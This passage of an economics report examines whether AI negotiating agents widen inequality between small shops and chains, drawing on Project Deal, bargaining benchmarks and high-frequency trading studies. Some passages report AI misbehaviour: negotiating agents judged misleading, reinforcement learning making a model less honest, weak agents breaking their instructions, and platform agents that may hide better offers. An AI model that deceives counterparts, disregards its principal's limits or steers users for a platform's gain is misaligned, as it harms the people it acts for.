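The main objection to the levelling argument is that an agent's value often depends on how good the other side's agent is. Suppose the chain and a shop compete for an order worth €100 in profit, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to the quality of its agent. If the chain's agent scores 80 and the shop's scores 20, the shop has a 20% chance of winning, for an expected profit of €20. If a public programme gives the shop an agent that scores 40, its chance rises to a third. But if the chain then upgrades to an agent that scores 160, the shop's chance falls back to 20%, even though its agent is twice as good as before.

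Optimists can reply that many uses of agents are not contests. Suppose suppliers' prices for a wheel are equally likely to fall anywhere between €60 and €100. A shopkeeper who asks one supplier pays €80 on average. With a basic agent that collects four quotes, the shop can expect to pay €68. The chain's agent collects thirty-nine quotes and can expect to pay €61. The basic agent therefore saves the shop €12, compared with the chain's €19, and the chain's better search does not reduce the shop's saving as long as wheels don't run out.

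Similarly, an agent that correctly claims a tax refund for the shop gets it the full refund, whatever software the chain uses. Sharp and colleagues think publicly provided agents could fill in forms and look for unclaimed benefits, which would help people on low incomes most. They also warn that if governments design services around agents, citizens without one will be worse off than they are now.

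The two kinds of task are sometimes hard to separate. If the government has a fixed sum for small-business grants, each well-written application lowers the others' chances, and filling in the form becomes a contest. This has already happened with job applications. Shahidi and colleagues note that applying has become so easy that many firms receive several times as many applications as they used to, which makes it harder for them to pick the right person.

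Sellers can turn search into a contest too. Price differences between sellers largely persisted on the internet, partly because sellers made their offers harder to compare. Many economists had expected easy comparison to eliminate these differences. A supplier could also make its offers harder for the shop's agent to compare, for instance by advertising the wheel at €62 and adding the charge for spokes at the end. The shop would then need an agent good enough to detect such tactics, so relative quality would matter again.

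On the other hand, good search can make up for weak bargaining. Against the chain's tougher agent, the shop made €10 on a crate of brake pads without the importer and €17.50 with it. An agent that only finds the importer therefore recovers €7.50 of the €10 that the shop lost to the chain's better bargaining. This is perhaps the best reply to the objection, but it works only where another supplier exists.

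Krier plays down the risk of lasting inequality by observing that a billionaire's phone is no more powerful than anyone else's. Agents may turn out differently, because a billionaire who gains little from a second phone might gain a lot from a thousand times as much compute. Shahidi and colleagues expect that if an agent performs better with more compute, its price will depend on how much it uses, and the bill for a high-stakes deal could be large.

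Other researchers have proposed checking agents' abilities and letting them deal only with others of similar capability. Pattison and colleagues mention this remedy, though they don't expect an easy solution. Matching agents this way might work among the forty shops, but it wouldn't help a shop that has to buy from the chain because nobody else sells the part.

### Who would provide the agents

The most ambitious proposal is universal basic agency, which Sharp and colleagues call a promising idea. It treats access to an agent as a primary good, the philosopher John Rawls's term for things people need whatever they want from life, such as basic liberties and an income. Justice would then require that everyone have an agent good enough to be useful, even if others have stronger agents or more of them. The proposal doesn't specify how good the agent must be or who would pay for it. Sharp and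 colleagues ask whether a government should offer its own agent, known as a public option, or subsidise private ones.

No existing law appears to guarantee such a minimum. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) found in *Regulating AI Agents* that the European Union's AI Act deals with access to the benefits of AI mainly through non-binding provisions. For example, it encourages companies to design systems that people with limited digital skills can use. It also gives small and medium-sized firms preferential access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test AI systems under supervision, but neither measure entitles a person or small business to an agent.

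A useful minimum would need to cover reliability as well as intelligence. Gardhouse and colleagues report that in 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine. Employees talked it into steep discounts, and it repeatedly sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. An improved version later ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Agents have become much more capable since, but a shop would still be better off with no agent than with one that customers can persuade to give away its goods.

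Krier proposes that governments or philanthropists pay for basic agents for people on low incomes, much as states pay for public defenders. He also suggests vouchers, modelled on Sweden's school vouchers, that people could spend with a provider of their choice. The vouchers would be generous for purposes such as healthcare decisions, education and voting, but wouldn't cover minor matters such as a parking dispute. Alternatively or in addition, everyone could get an allowance of compute to use as they liked. He expects the cost to approach zero as agents become a commodity. This is plausible if the standard of agent is fixed, given how fast prices have fallen, but much less so if the state has to keep up with what the rich can buy. The comparison with public defenders is awkward here, because a defendant's chances depend partly on how good the prosecutor is.

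Nobody seems to have tried vouchers for agents. The nearest precedents are in digital public services, where governments have a mixed record. Sharp and colleagues cite Taiwan's digital infrastructure as an encouraging example, though it predates today's agents.

Governments can also pay for the inputs. In Switzerland, according to Mozilla, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, training data and code. Taxpayers paid for the training and anyone may use the model, but users have to find their own machines and engineers. For a small language community, a model like this could matter more than a subsidy, since a subsidy can't buy a good commercial agent in a language that companies ignore. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand has built speech models for te reo Māori, for which there is almost no commercial market. Under its licence,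 the communities that contributed recordings keep control of them.

Sharp and colleagues warn that forcing companies to share compute could take resources away from big projects that benefit society. Publicly funded machines avoid taking compute from anyone directly, but governments would still have to raise the money or divert it from other uses.

The remaining proposal is that developers should build agents that serve the user rather than a platform. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar argued for this in 2025 and called such agents "agent advocates". Shahidi and colleagues make a similar distinction between agents that users bring with them and "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends out like shoes at a bowling alley. The platform's agent is easy to use and has access to data that outsiders can't see, but it may steer users towards whatever earns the platform most and fail to mention better offers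 elsewhere. If the marketplace's free agent never shows a shop the importer's crates, the shop won't know it has them as a fallback.

Users who have their own agent generally pay for the subscription and the compute. Some providers might offer free agents funded by advertising, but those agents might favour the advertisers. Pattison and colleagues propose a presumption that people may use an authorised agent wherever they could act themselves, but their proposal does not guarantee anyone an agent. They would hold agents to the duties that the law already places on human agents, including loyalty and care.

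Parts of this already exist. People can give today's agents access to their accounts, and engineers have extended ordinary login standards so that an agent can prove who authorised it. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of an AI AGENT Act in June 2026. In Britain, the public research agency ARIA has taken up the broader idea, and Obadia's (2026) programme thesis for the agency describes a future in which agents are people's "faithful representatives". Both the draft and the programme are still a long way from a working guarantee.

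### Equal access and unequal benefit

Even if everyone had the same agent, some people would get more out of it than others. Sharp and colleagues argue that results depend on how well users know their field, how closely they supervise the agent and how far they build it into their work. They cite a field experiment in Kenya, published by Otis, Clarke and colleagues in 2026, which found that generative AI had an uneven impact on entrepreneurs' performance.

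Equal access to an agent could help experienced users more than beginners. Suppose two shopkeepers receive the same five suggestions from the same agent. Three would each add €100 a month, and two would each cost €150 a month. An experienced shopkeeper rejects the two bad suggestions and gains €300 a month, while a beginner follows all five and gains nothing. A subsidy that gave both of them the agent would widen the gap between them, although it would leave neither worse off.

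Several workplace studies suggest the opposite. Sharp and colleagues note that AI tools raised the productivity of less experienced staff in some firms. The difference may arise because an employer has already decided what staff should do, whereas an entrepreneur has to work that out. Sharp and colleagues doubt that the workplace results will apply to agents that manage a whole process with little human input.

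Better design could narrow the gap in benefits. People can now give agents instructions in ordinary language, and Sharp and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's rapid growth in low- and middle-income countries to its conversational interface. They also suggest agents that explain their reasoning and teach users during use, so that beginners might learn to recognise bad suggestions. A programme that pays for access but not training will probably help people who already run their businesses well the most.

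### Dependence on one public provider

A government that wants to guarantee access quickly might sign a contract with a single company. Sharp and colleagues warn that this could lock users in, weaken competition and reinforce inequality. After five years, for example, a shop's agent would hold its supplier history, its customers' preferences and all its standing instructions. If the provider then raised its price or let the quality decline, both the shop and the government would find it hard to leave. The provider would then dominate the shops, even though the programme was meant to prevent such dominance.

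If the shops all used a single provider, their agents would also be very alike, so a chain that rehearsed its opponent shaping against one model could use what it learned against every shop. Publishing the model's weights would reduce the lock-in by letting other companies host it, but would also make it easier for the chain to rehearse.

Vouchers are safer on both counts, since shops could choose different agents and move their money elsewhere. Some risk would remain, because most shops might still pick the same cheap model. A government could reduce that risk further by paying only providers that let users take their records and instructions with them when they leave. It could also keep a modest public agent for people no company wants to serve, such as those whose language has very few speakers.

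## Evidence on whether stronger agents get better deals

Researchers have only recently begun to measure how much a shop with a basic agent would lose to a chain with a better one. The most realistic test so far is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which agents haggled over people's real belongings on their behalf, and the people with stronger agents got better prices. Other experiments only partly agree, finding that some highly capable models bargain badly and that an agent that knows more about the other side often gets a worse deal.

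### A market run by agents

In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office and gave each of them a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each person's answers became the instructions for that person's agent. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in a Slack channel without checking back with anyone. (One participant asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy, and got one.)

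Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only the deals from one all-Opus version were honored. Its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants later met to exchange the goods. They learned which version was real, and that the models had differed, only after filling in a survey.

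Project Deal assigned models to people at random, which makes its results much more informative than a comparison of paying customers would be. People who buy a stronger agent probably also differ from other people in wealth, experience and what they trade, whereas in Project Deal the same people offered the same goods in every version.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
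|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The effects on prices and the number of deals meet this standard, but those on satisfaction and an item's chance of selling do not.

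The price differences are large for such cheap goods. The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05, so an Opus seller's extra $2.68 was more than a fifth of the median price. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $38 through Haiku and $65 through Opus. A laboratory-grown ruby sold for $35 through Haiku, which started at $40 and then lowered the price. Opus started at $60, and competing bidders raised the price to $65.

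When both sides had the same model, their advantages almost cancelled out. An Opus seller raised the price by $2.68 and an Opus buyer lowered it by $2.45, so two Opus agents should agree on a price only 23 cents higher than two Haiku agents would. A better agent therefore improved its owner's price mainly at the other party's expense.

Other participants might also have made some of the extra deals otherwise. The real all-Opus market produced 186 deals, while the other three markets averaged about 199, so there is no sign that stronger agents increased total trade.

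Anthropic points out that only the assignment of models to participants was random, not which deals went through. If Opus was better at finding promising partners, the price estimates may overstate how much better it haggled.

### Losing without noticing

After the trading, participants saw their results from all four markets and rated them. On a fairness scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results. Tossing a coin 28 times would give a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

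Anthropic infers that people with weaker agents may not realise that they are worse off. Only 61 people started the survey and 52 finished it, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. Both satisfaction and the rankings did lean slightly towards Opus. The fairness averages may also hide a difference, because if the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, a weak agent's bad purchases and bad sales would pull the average in opposite directions.

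Even so, these participants had a better chance of noticing than most people would. They could compare four versions of their own trades, so the owner of the folding bike could see both $38 and $65. In an ordinary market, an owner whose agent got $38 would never learn about the $65.

### The gap over a hundred trades

Suppose someone uses Haiku instead of Opus for 50 sales and 50 purchases. They receive $134 less for what they sell (50 × $2.68) and pay $122.50 more for what they buy (50 × $2.45), for a total loss of $256.50. At the mean price of $20.05, the 100 trades are worth $2,005, so the loss is about 13% of that total.

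This calculation assumes that:

- the estimates reflect the model itself, and not a better choice of partners;
- the goods resemble those in the experiment, with similar prices and as much room to haggle;
- the advantage stays the same from the first trade to the hundredth, so nobody learns, upgrades or looks for other partners;
- the same hundred trades go ahead with either model.

The estimates are also imprecise. If the errors in the two price effects are independent, the p-values imply a 95% range of roughly $100 to $410.

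The last assumption is probably the least realistic, because people with Haiku completed fewer deals. The four markets produced 782 deals, each between two people, so the average participant made about 5.7 deals per market. If the mixed markets had the same average, people with Opus made about 6.7 deals and people with Haiku about 4.6. Someone with Haiku would then complete 69 trades in the time someone with Opus completed 100. The worse prices on those 69 trades would cost about $177. The loss from missing the other 31 depends on how much the person would have gained from each, which cannot be determined from the prices. Assuming a gain of $5 each, the total loss would be about $332.

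### Other contests between strong and weak models

The gap appears to be smaller in retail negotiations. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a 2025 study of consumer markets by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, in which buyers with weaker agents tended to pay around 2% more than they would have if both agents had been equally capable. In Project Deal, the buyer's disadvantage was about 12% of the mean price. The difference may be because a new phone has a well-known retail price, which limits how much a bad negotiator can overpay, while a broken folding bike has no such price.

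Even 2% can matter to a business with thin margins. If a shop buys a crate of brake pads for €80 and resells it for €100, paying 2% more would cost it €1.60, or 8% of its profit. Paying 12% more would cost it nearly half its profit.

Weak agents can also fail to follow their instructions, whether or not the other side's agent is stronger. In one of Zhu and colleagues' simulated sales, the buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost about $1,000. The agent negotiated a discount but then bought the phone for $900.

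In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models each ran a simulated online business for a year and bargained with the same suppliers, each of which followed one of six patterns of behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 won the largest share of the available bargaining range, 81%, and Kimi K2.6 the smallest, 60%. If a supplier's price started at €100 and could fall no lower than €60, an 81% share would mean paying about €68 and a 60% share €76.

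The choice of model mattered about four times as much as the supplier's pattern of behaviour. But the models' ranking changed with the type of supplier, and some models moved by as many as thirteen places. A shop that chose its agent by overall ranking could therefore still have a poor negotiator for the supplier it dealt with most.

*PieArena* (2026) compares more than 25,000 negotiations between agents with 167 sessions involving people at an elite business school, and reports that the best agents negotiated as well as MBA students. Few shopkeepers could match that standard by themselves, so the result also gives the levelling view some support.

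In December 2026, Yale University announced another analysis, of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. According to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), the university promised clear answers about which model wins and why, but its announcement named neither the models nor the winner.

### Whether instructions can make up for a weaker model

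Project Deal gives little support to the idea that a small business could cheaply make up for a weaker model by giving it good instructions. Some participants told their agents to lowball and negotiate hard, while others wanted their colleagues to think of them as nice. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the difference was about $1 and not statistically significant. Aggressive instructions also had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid.

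However, participants chose their own instructions, while their models were assigned at random. The aggressive sellers also set higher asking prices, so they differed from the others in more than tone. With only 69 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) addressed this problem by deliberately varying the instructions. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and told Claude in a five-minute chat what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched books to one another and haggled on an open trading floor. Afterwards, Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did.

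Project Swap also tested how well the agents knew the people they acted for. Each participant ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared that ranking with the agent's guess. The two rankings agreed on which of two books the participant preferred for 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat. A stronger model cannot do much for someone who has not told it what they want, since Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their owners, and much less because of how they traded.

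Other researchers have found larger effects from instructions. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) kept the model the same and varied the people who wrote its instructions. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) summarises the result: the agents' deals reproduced and amplified differences between those people. Giving everyone the same model would therefore not guarantee equal prices.

An international competition run by MIT researchers supports the same conclusion. According to MIT Sloan, entrants from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for agents, which then took part in over 180,000 negotiations. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that warmer agents got better results. Instructions mattered more in the competition than in Project Deal, perhaps because the competitors were trying to write winning prompts, while many of Project Deal's participants were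 trying to be pleasant to colleagues or to amuse them. The competition's results also suggest that skill at writing prompts is itself a resource, which a chain can get by hiring someone who has it.

### When the provider matters more than capability

Liang and Xu most directly challenge the idea that a stronger model simply gets a better deal. They ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba (Qwen). A seller could produce goods for 30 each, and a buyer could resell them for 60. The two agents took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. Both got nothing if the talks failed.

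More capable models created more surplus. The strongest tier realised 98.9% of the possible gain and the weakest tier 91.0%. Models in the weakest tier also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, despite instructions to reject such offers. The rate was 0.6% in the middle tier and zero in the top one. A shop could guard against this failure without a better model by having ordinary software check that each contract is profitable before the agent signs it.

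The division of the surplus followed a different pattern. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. When Liang and Xu paired the three companies' flagship models with one another, swapping which model bought and which sold changed the division by 7 to 18 percentage points.

Qwen's flagship was the weakest seller in these contests, keeping only 27% of the surplus, compared with 48% for Google's. If the chain were selling a shop a crate of brake pads and they had €40 of surplus to divide, the chain would keep €10.80 with Qwen's model and €19.20 with Google's. Yet when Qwen's flagship bargained with a copy of itself, it realised slightly more of the possible surplus than OpenAI's flagship did, so the chain could pay for a very capable model and still sell badly.

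Capability did matter between models from the same company. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the surplus and a buyer using the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. Swapping the two models' roles as buyer and seller changed the split by about 17 percentage points. This agrees with Project Deal, where both models came from Anthropic.

Liang and Xu conclude that a more capable model's advantage in dividing the surplus disappears when the models come from different providers. Their experiments do not fully establish this, because they tested only flagship models against each other across providers. The gap between one provider's weakest model and another's strongest might outweigh any difference in bargaining style. The safer conclusion is that among strong models, capability is a poor guide to which one will get the better price.

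### An instruction to be patient

The discount factors in the agents' instructions had the largest influence on how the agents divided the surplus. Liang and Xu gave each agent a discount factor, which sets how much a deal is worth if it comes one round later. An agent with a factor of 0.9 loses 10% of the deal's value with each round of delay, and one with a factor of 0.4 loses 60%. Both agents knew both factors. The discount factors explained 90% of the variation in surplus shares that the experimental design produced. The models' capability, the level of demand and the choice of who made the first offer together explained the other 10%.

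The economist Ariel Rubinstein's model of bargaining shows why patience is so powerful. Suppose both sides know the size of the surplus. Let *b* be the share that the buyer keeps when it makes the offer, and *s* the share that the seller keeps when the seller does. The buyer has to offer the seller as much as the seller could get by waiting a round, and the same holds in reverse:

1 − *b* = (seller's factor) × *s*

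1 − *s* = (buyer's factor) × *b*

Solving the two equations gives

*b* = (1 − seller's factor) ÷ (1 − buyer's factor × seller's factor).

| Buyer's factor | Seller's factor | Buyer's predicted share when it offers first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 53% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 27% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 94% |

Circumstances usually limit a human bargainer's patience, but an agent's patience is a setting that can be changed at no cost. Liang and Xu found that a well-chosen setting noticeably raised the principal's payoff, although the best choice depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling. A small shop could use this as easily as a retail chain, which supports the levelling view.

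The 90% figure depends on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and they varied patience over a very wide range. The factors compared are also those of the experiments in which each model faced a copy of itself. If the figure comes from those experiments, neither side had a capability advantage that could have affected the split.

More important, both agents in the experiment had reason to believe the numbers. A shop that needs brake pads by Friday can tell its agent to act as though it could wait a month, but the chain's agent may not believe it, especially if the chain knows how quickly the shop sells its stock. The chain could easily wait a month for any one customer. The patience that matters in a real market may be how long a principal can actually wait.

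### When knowing more means getting less

A chain with ten years of records may be able to estimate the most a shop would pay. Standard theory predicts that this knowledge would let it take most of the surplus. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found the opposite with ordinary language models.

The same model played both buyer and seller, and only what each side knew varied. The two bargained over cheap goods such as rice and soap for up to six rounds. In each round, both sent a message and named a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's price, they traded at the midpoint. Each side had a limit, which was the highest price the buyer would pay or the lowest the seller would accept. An informed agent knew both limits, while an uninformed one knew only its own and the range containing the other's.

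All five models in the study did better when they were the uninformed side. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the buyer got 52% of the surplus when both sides knew everything, 70% when only the seller was informed, and 32% when only the buyer was. The effect was weakest in the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, whose uninformed buyer still got 58%.

The opening offers help explain the result. Suppose the seller of a bag of rice will accept no less than $1.80 and the buyer will pay up to $2.70. An uninformed buyer, who knows only that the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10, might open at $1.50, not knowing that this is below the seller's limit. The seller, who knows the buyer's limit, opens at a moderate $2.40 and then concedes. If they settle at $2.07, the buyer gets 63 cents of the 90-cent surplus. In the experiments, uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's true limit in about two-thirds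 of negotiations, while informed agents made more moderate opening offers and conceded more.

The informed agents tried to use what they knew. A language model that judged the transcripts rated these agents as misleading on average and their uninformed opponents as somewhat trusting. Yet the deception did not get the informed agents better prices. Rules that make agents disclose more to each other could therefore have unexpected effects on who benefits.

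Training may remove this weakness. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model to maximise its profit using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for good results. The model became better at negotiating but less honest. When they trained the buyer and seller together, the two came to bargain aggressively, which favoured the seller and reduced their combined gains. A chain can afford this kind of training more easily than a shop can, and its records would provide realistic practice material. The finding that knowledge doesn't lead to better deals may therefore hold only for agents used without further training.

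### Capability, information and instructions

The experiments seem to contradict one another partly because they changed different things.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Cause it can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Project Deal | Opus or Haiku, assigned at random | Capability, within one provider |
| Project Swap, re-runs | Models and instructions | Capability and instructions |
| *E-Commerce Bench* | The model, against the same kinds of supplier | The whole model, including its provider's style |
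| Imas, Lee and Misra | The people writing the instructions | Instructions |
| Liang and Xu | Provider, tier and stated patience, in separate blocks | Each of the three, but only in part |
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | What each side knew about the other's limit | Information |

Much of the disagreement disappears when the effect of a model's strength is separated from the effect of its provider's style. Project Deal and Liang and Xu both found that when two models come from the same company, the stronger one gets the better price. The provider's style matters when the models come from different companies, a comparison Project Deal did not make.

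The evidence on instructions is less consistent, probably because the term covers very different things, from telling an agent to be aggressive, which changes its tone and perhaps little else, to giving it a discount factor, which changes its objective.

The effect of information also depends on what it is about. Agents in Project Swap did worse for their owners because they knew too little about what those owners wanted, while agents in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiments did worse when they knew the other side's limit. A chain's sales records could help its agent understand what the chain wants, but if they also reveal the other side's limit, they could hurt an agent that has had no further training.

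None of these experiments gave one side every advantage at once. A chain might have a strong model, a specialist to write its prompts, private records and the compute to train on them. Those advantages could reinforce one another, or a strong model could make the specialist unnecessary.

### From a better price to dominance

Project Deal shows that stronger agents had an advantage in individual deals, and it offers suggestive evidence that the losers often fail to notice. It does not show that stronger agents have a lasting ability to set terms that others must accept. The market ran for a week, any agent could refuse an offer, and dozens of other people were trading. Most goods changed hands once, so neither side had the long relationship needed to practise the extortion that Press and Dyson described.

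Whether the advantage would last depends first on who can buy the stronger agent. On price alone, moving from Haiku to Opus was worth about $2.57 a trade. If the upgrade cost less than that and anyone could buy it, people who understood this would upgrade, and the two price effects would almost cancel. The gap would last if a company kept its best model for itself, or if the best results required more compute than small traders could afford.

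A stronger agent's advantage also depends on whether the weaker side can go elsewhere. In *E-Commerce Bench*, the suppliers that conceded least made up 11% of the honest suppliers but received 4.8% of what the agents spent with honest suppliers. Each of the five groups that conceded more received at least 14%. Hard bargaining seems to have driven customers away, whether or not the agents avoided those suppliers on purpose. A shop that can buy only from the chain doesn't have this protection.

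When buying an item again from the same honest supplier, 16 of the 18 models paid slightly more than would be expected if the prices they had obtained came in random order. This is weak evidence that terms can worsen over a long relationship, though the suppliers were simulated and had no advantage in data or compute.

People who do not know they are getting worse deals have no reason to switch to another agent or supplier, so an unnoticed gap could last even in a market with plenty of choice. Most traders would struggle to detect a gap like the one in Project Deal. Anthropic estimated it from 782 deals across four versions of the same market, while the average participant made fewer than six deals in each. Someone selling a single used bike has no other prices to compare, but forty shops that buy identical crates of brake pads can compare what the chain charged each of them.

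## Evidence on whether faster or more numerous agents crowd others out

Agents also compete without bargaining, by reaching a resource first or by sending more requests for it than anyone else. The best-measured real case is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell on financial exchanges within fractions of a second. Most of these programs are much simpler than today's AI agents, but they act for different principals in a shared environment, and some run on far more expensive equipment than others.

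### How a latency race works

Latency is the delay between an event and a reaction to it. Suppose a trading firm has a standing offer on the London Stock Exchange to sell shares at £10.00.

1. The price of a related asset jumps in Chicago, and everyone watching can tell that the shares are now worth £10.02.
2. The firm's program sends a message to cancel the offer, which is now out of date, or "stale".
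3. At almost the same moment, other firms' programs send orders to buy at £10.00.
4. The exchange processes the messages one at a time. If the cancellation comes first, all the buyers fail. If a buyer comes first, it gains 2p a share at the seller's expense, and everyone else fails.

High-frequency trading firms race one another to act on public information. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, point out that one firm would win even if they all saw the news at the same instant and had identical equipment, because the exchange has to process one message first. A tiny lead in speed can therefore be worth a lot, and firms have paid for microwave links between cities and for space on the roofs of exchanges. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) compares the result to a prisoner's dilemma, since every firm has to invest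 in speed to avoid losing to the others.

### Who wins the races and who pays

Ordinary market data show who traded but not who raced to trade and lost. To identify the losers, Aquilina and colleagues used the exchange's complete message records, which Britain's financial regulator had obtained using its legal powers. The records contained about 2.2 billion messages about the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015.

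The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in these shares. The top three firms won about 55% of the races, and the top six won 82%. The same six had 87% of the losses, so they were mostly racing one another.

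The six leading firms took about 80% of the offers traded in races but had supplied only 42% of them, so on balance they were taking stale offers from everyone else. An average race was worth only about £2, and a fifth of races lost money within a second. Over a year, however, Aquilina and colleagues estimated the total at about £60 million in Britain and, by extrapolation, $5 billion in stock markets worldwide.

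Firms that post offers charge other traders a little more to cover these losses. This adds about 50p to the cost of a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues think households saving for retirement need not worry about this, but a fund trading £100 million would pay about £5,000. They estimate that a market design that eliminates these races, such as batch auctions, would cut investors' trading costs by 17%.

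The fastest firms seem to take money from other traders more than they drive them out. Firms outside the top six still supplied 58% of the offers taken in races. In the theoretical model that Aquilina and colleagues use, a slow firm can stay in business by charging enough to cover its losses, though it makes no profit. Computerised trading has also made trading cheaper overall since the 1990s, so investors may be better off than they were with human traders. The data cover only nine weeks, too short a period to show whether the same six firms stay ahead from year to year.

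### Later measurements

Few researchers can repeat the London study, because exchanges rarely release failed orders. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examined data from a Chicago futures exchange and found transactions within microseconds of each other. Races are the leading explanation, but the public data leave out the failed attempts that would confirm it. The best figures on latency races are therefore still based on market data from 2015.

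Some newer evidence comes from dark pools, trading venues that don't display offers and that copy their prices from a public exchange, so their prices can be briefly out of date. Aquilina, Foley and colleagues found in *Sharks in the dark* that high-frequency traders almost never supplied offers in dark pools but frequently took them, often to exploit stale prices. This imposed large costs on the other participants, but executing trades at random times countered the practice.

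Cryptocurrency markets provide a clearer case of displacement. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (2025) followed 19 automated traders that profit from price differences between exchanges run by companies and exchanges run by software on a blockchain. The traders made an estimated $233.8 million from 7.2 million trades between August 2023 and March 2025. By early 2025, the top three were taking about 90% of the money, the smaller traders' share had shrunk, and some of the smaller traders had quit.

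Speed may not be the only reason, since these traders also depend on the firms that assemble the blockchain's blocks to include their transactions. Even so, in about a year and a half, a market with 19 competitors came close to having only three.

### Repricing faster than a rival

A speed advantage of a few hours can also matter in ordinary shopping. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, tracked prices at the five largest online retailers of allergy medicines. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly. The fastest firms reacted quickly to slower firms' price changes. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest retailer, and the weekly ones charged about 30% more.

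To see why a slow firm might charge more, suppose a bicycle shop reprices its inner tubes once a week and is thinking of cutting the price from €10 to €9. The cut will attract customers for a week if a rival chain also reprices weekly, but for only an hour if the chain reprices hourly, in which case the shop may as well stay at €10. The shop knows the chain's software will respond automatically, so the chain's speed commits it to responding without any need for a threat.

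In a letter to Britain's competition authority, MacKay and Brown warn that the fast firm's algorithm may raise every firm's prices, even though the fast firm slightly undercuts the slow one and so looks more competitive. When they fitted their model to the allergy medicines, it implied that differences in pricing technology had raised average prices by 5% and retailers' profits by 10%.

Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, consider a fast firm that also sticks to one pricing rule for a long time. Suppose the chain and a shop each sell a downloadable cycling map, which costs nothing to copy. If a unit of price in Brown and MacKay's example is €10 and a unit of demand is 1,000 maps, each seller's sales are

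1,000 − 75 × (its own price) + 50 × (the other's price).

| Situation | Chain's price | Shop's price | Maps sold (chain, shop) | Chain's profit | Shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices at the same time | €10.00 | €10.00 | 750, 750 | €7,500 | €7,500 |
| Chain reacts instantly | €10.48 | €11.43 | 786, 667 | €8,200 | €7,600 |
| Chain reacts instantly and keeps to its rule | €19.34 | €21.50 | 625, 354 | €12,100 | €7,600 |
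| The two form a cartel | €20.00 | €20.00 | 500, 500 | €10,000 | €10,000 |

In the third row, the chain charges €19.34 as long as the shop charges €21.50. If the shop charges anything else, the chain switches to whatever price earns the chain the most that day. The shop's best alternative is €11.43, to which the chain would respond with €10.48. The shop would then make the same €7,600 it makes at €21.50, so it gains nothing by changing its price.

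The shop makes slightly more profit than under ordinary competition but sells fewer than half as many maps. Customers lose the most, because they pay about twice the competitive price and buy fewer maps than they would from a cartel. The chain does better than it would in a cartel with equal shares, without any agreement from the shop.

The third row assumes that the chain reacts instantly and never changes its rule. A smaller lead in speed still helps. If the shop reprices once a day, a chain that keeps to its rule would have to react within about twelve hours to earn more than its share of a cartel's profits.

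The shop doesn't need to know that the chain has an algorithm. Brown and MacKay also simulate a rival that sees only its own prices and profits and gradually moves towards whatever price earns more. Whenever it tries a lower price, the fast firm cuts its price too, so the lower price attracts few customers and the rival learns to charge more. Lu and colleagues' shaper exploited a naive learner in a very similar way, but needed much more practice.

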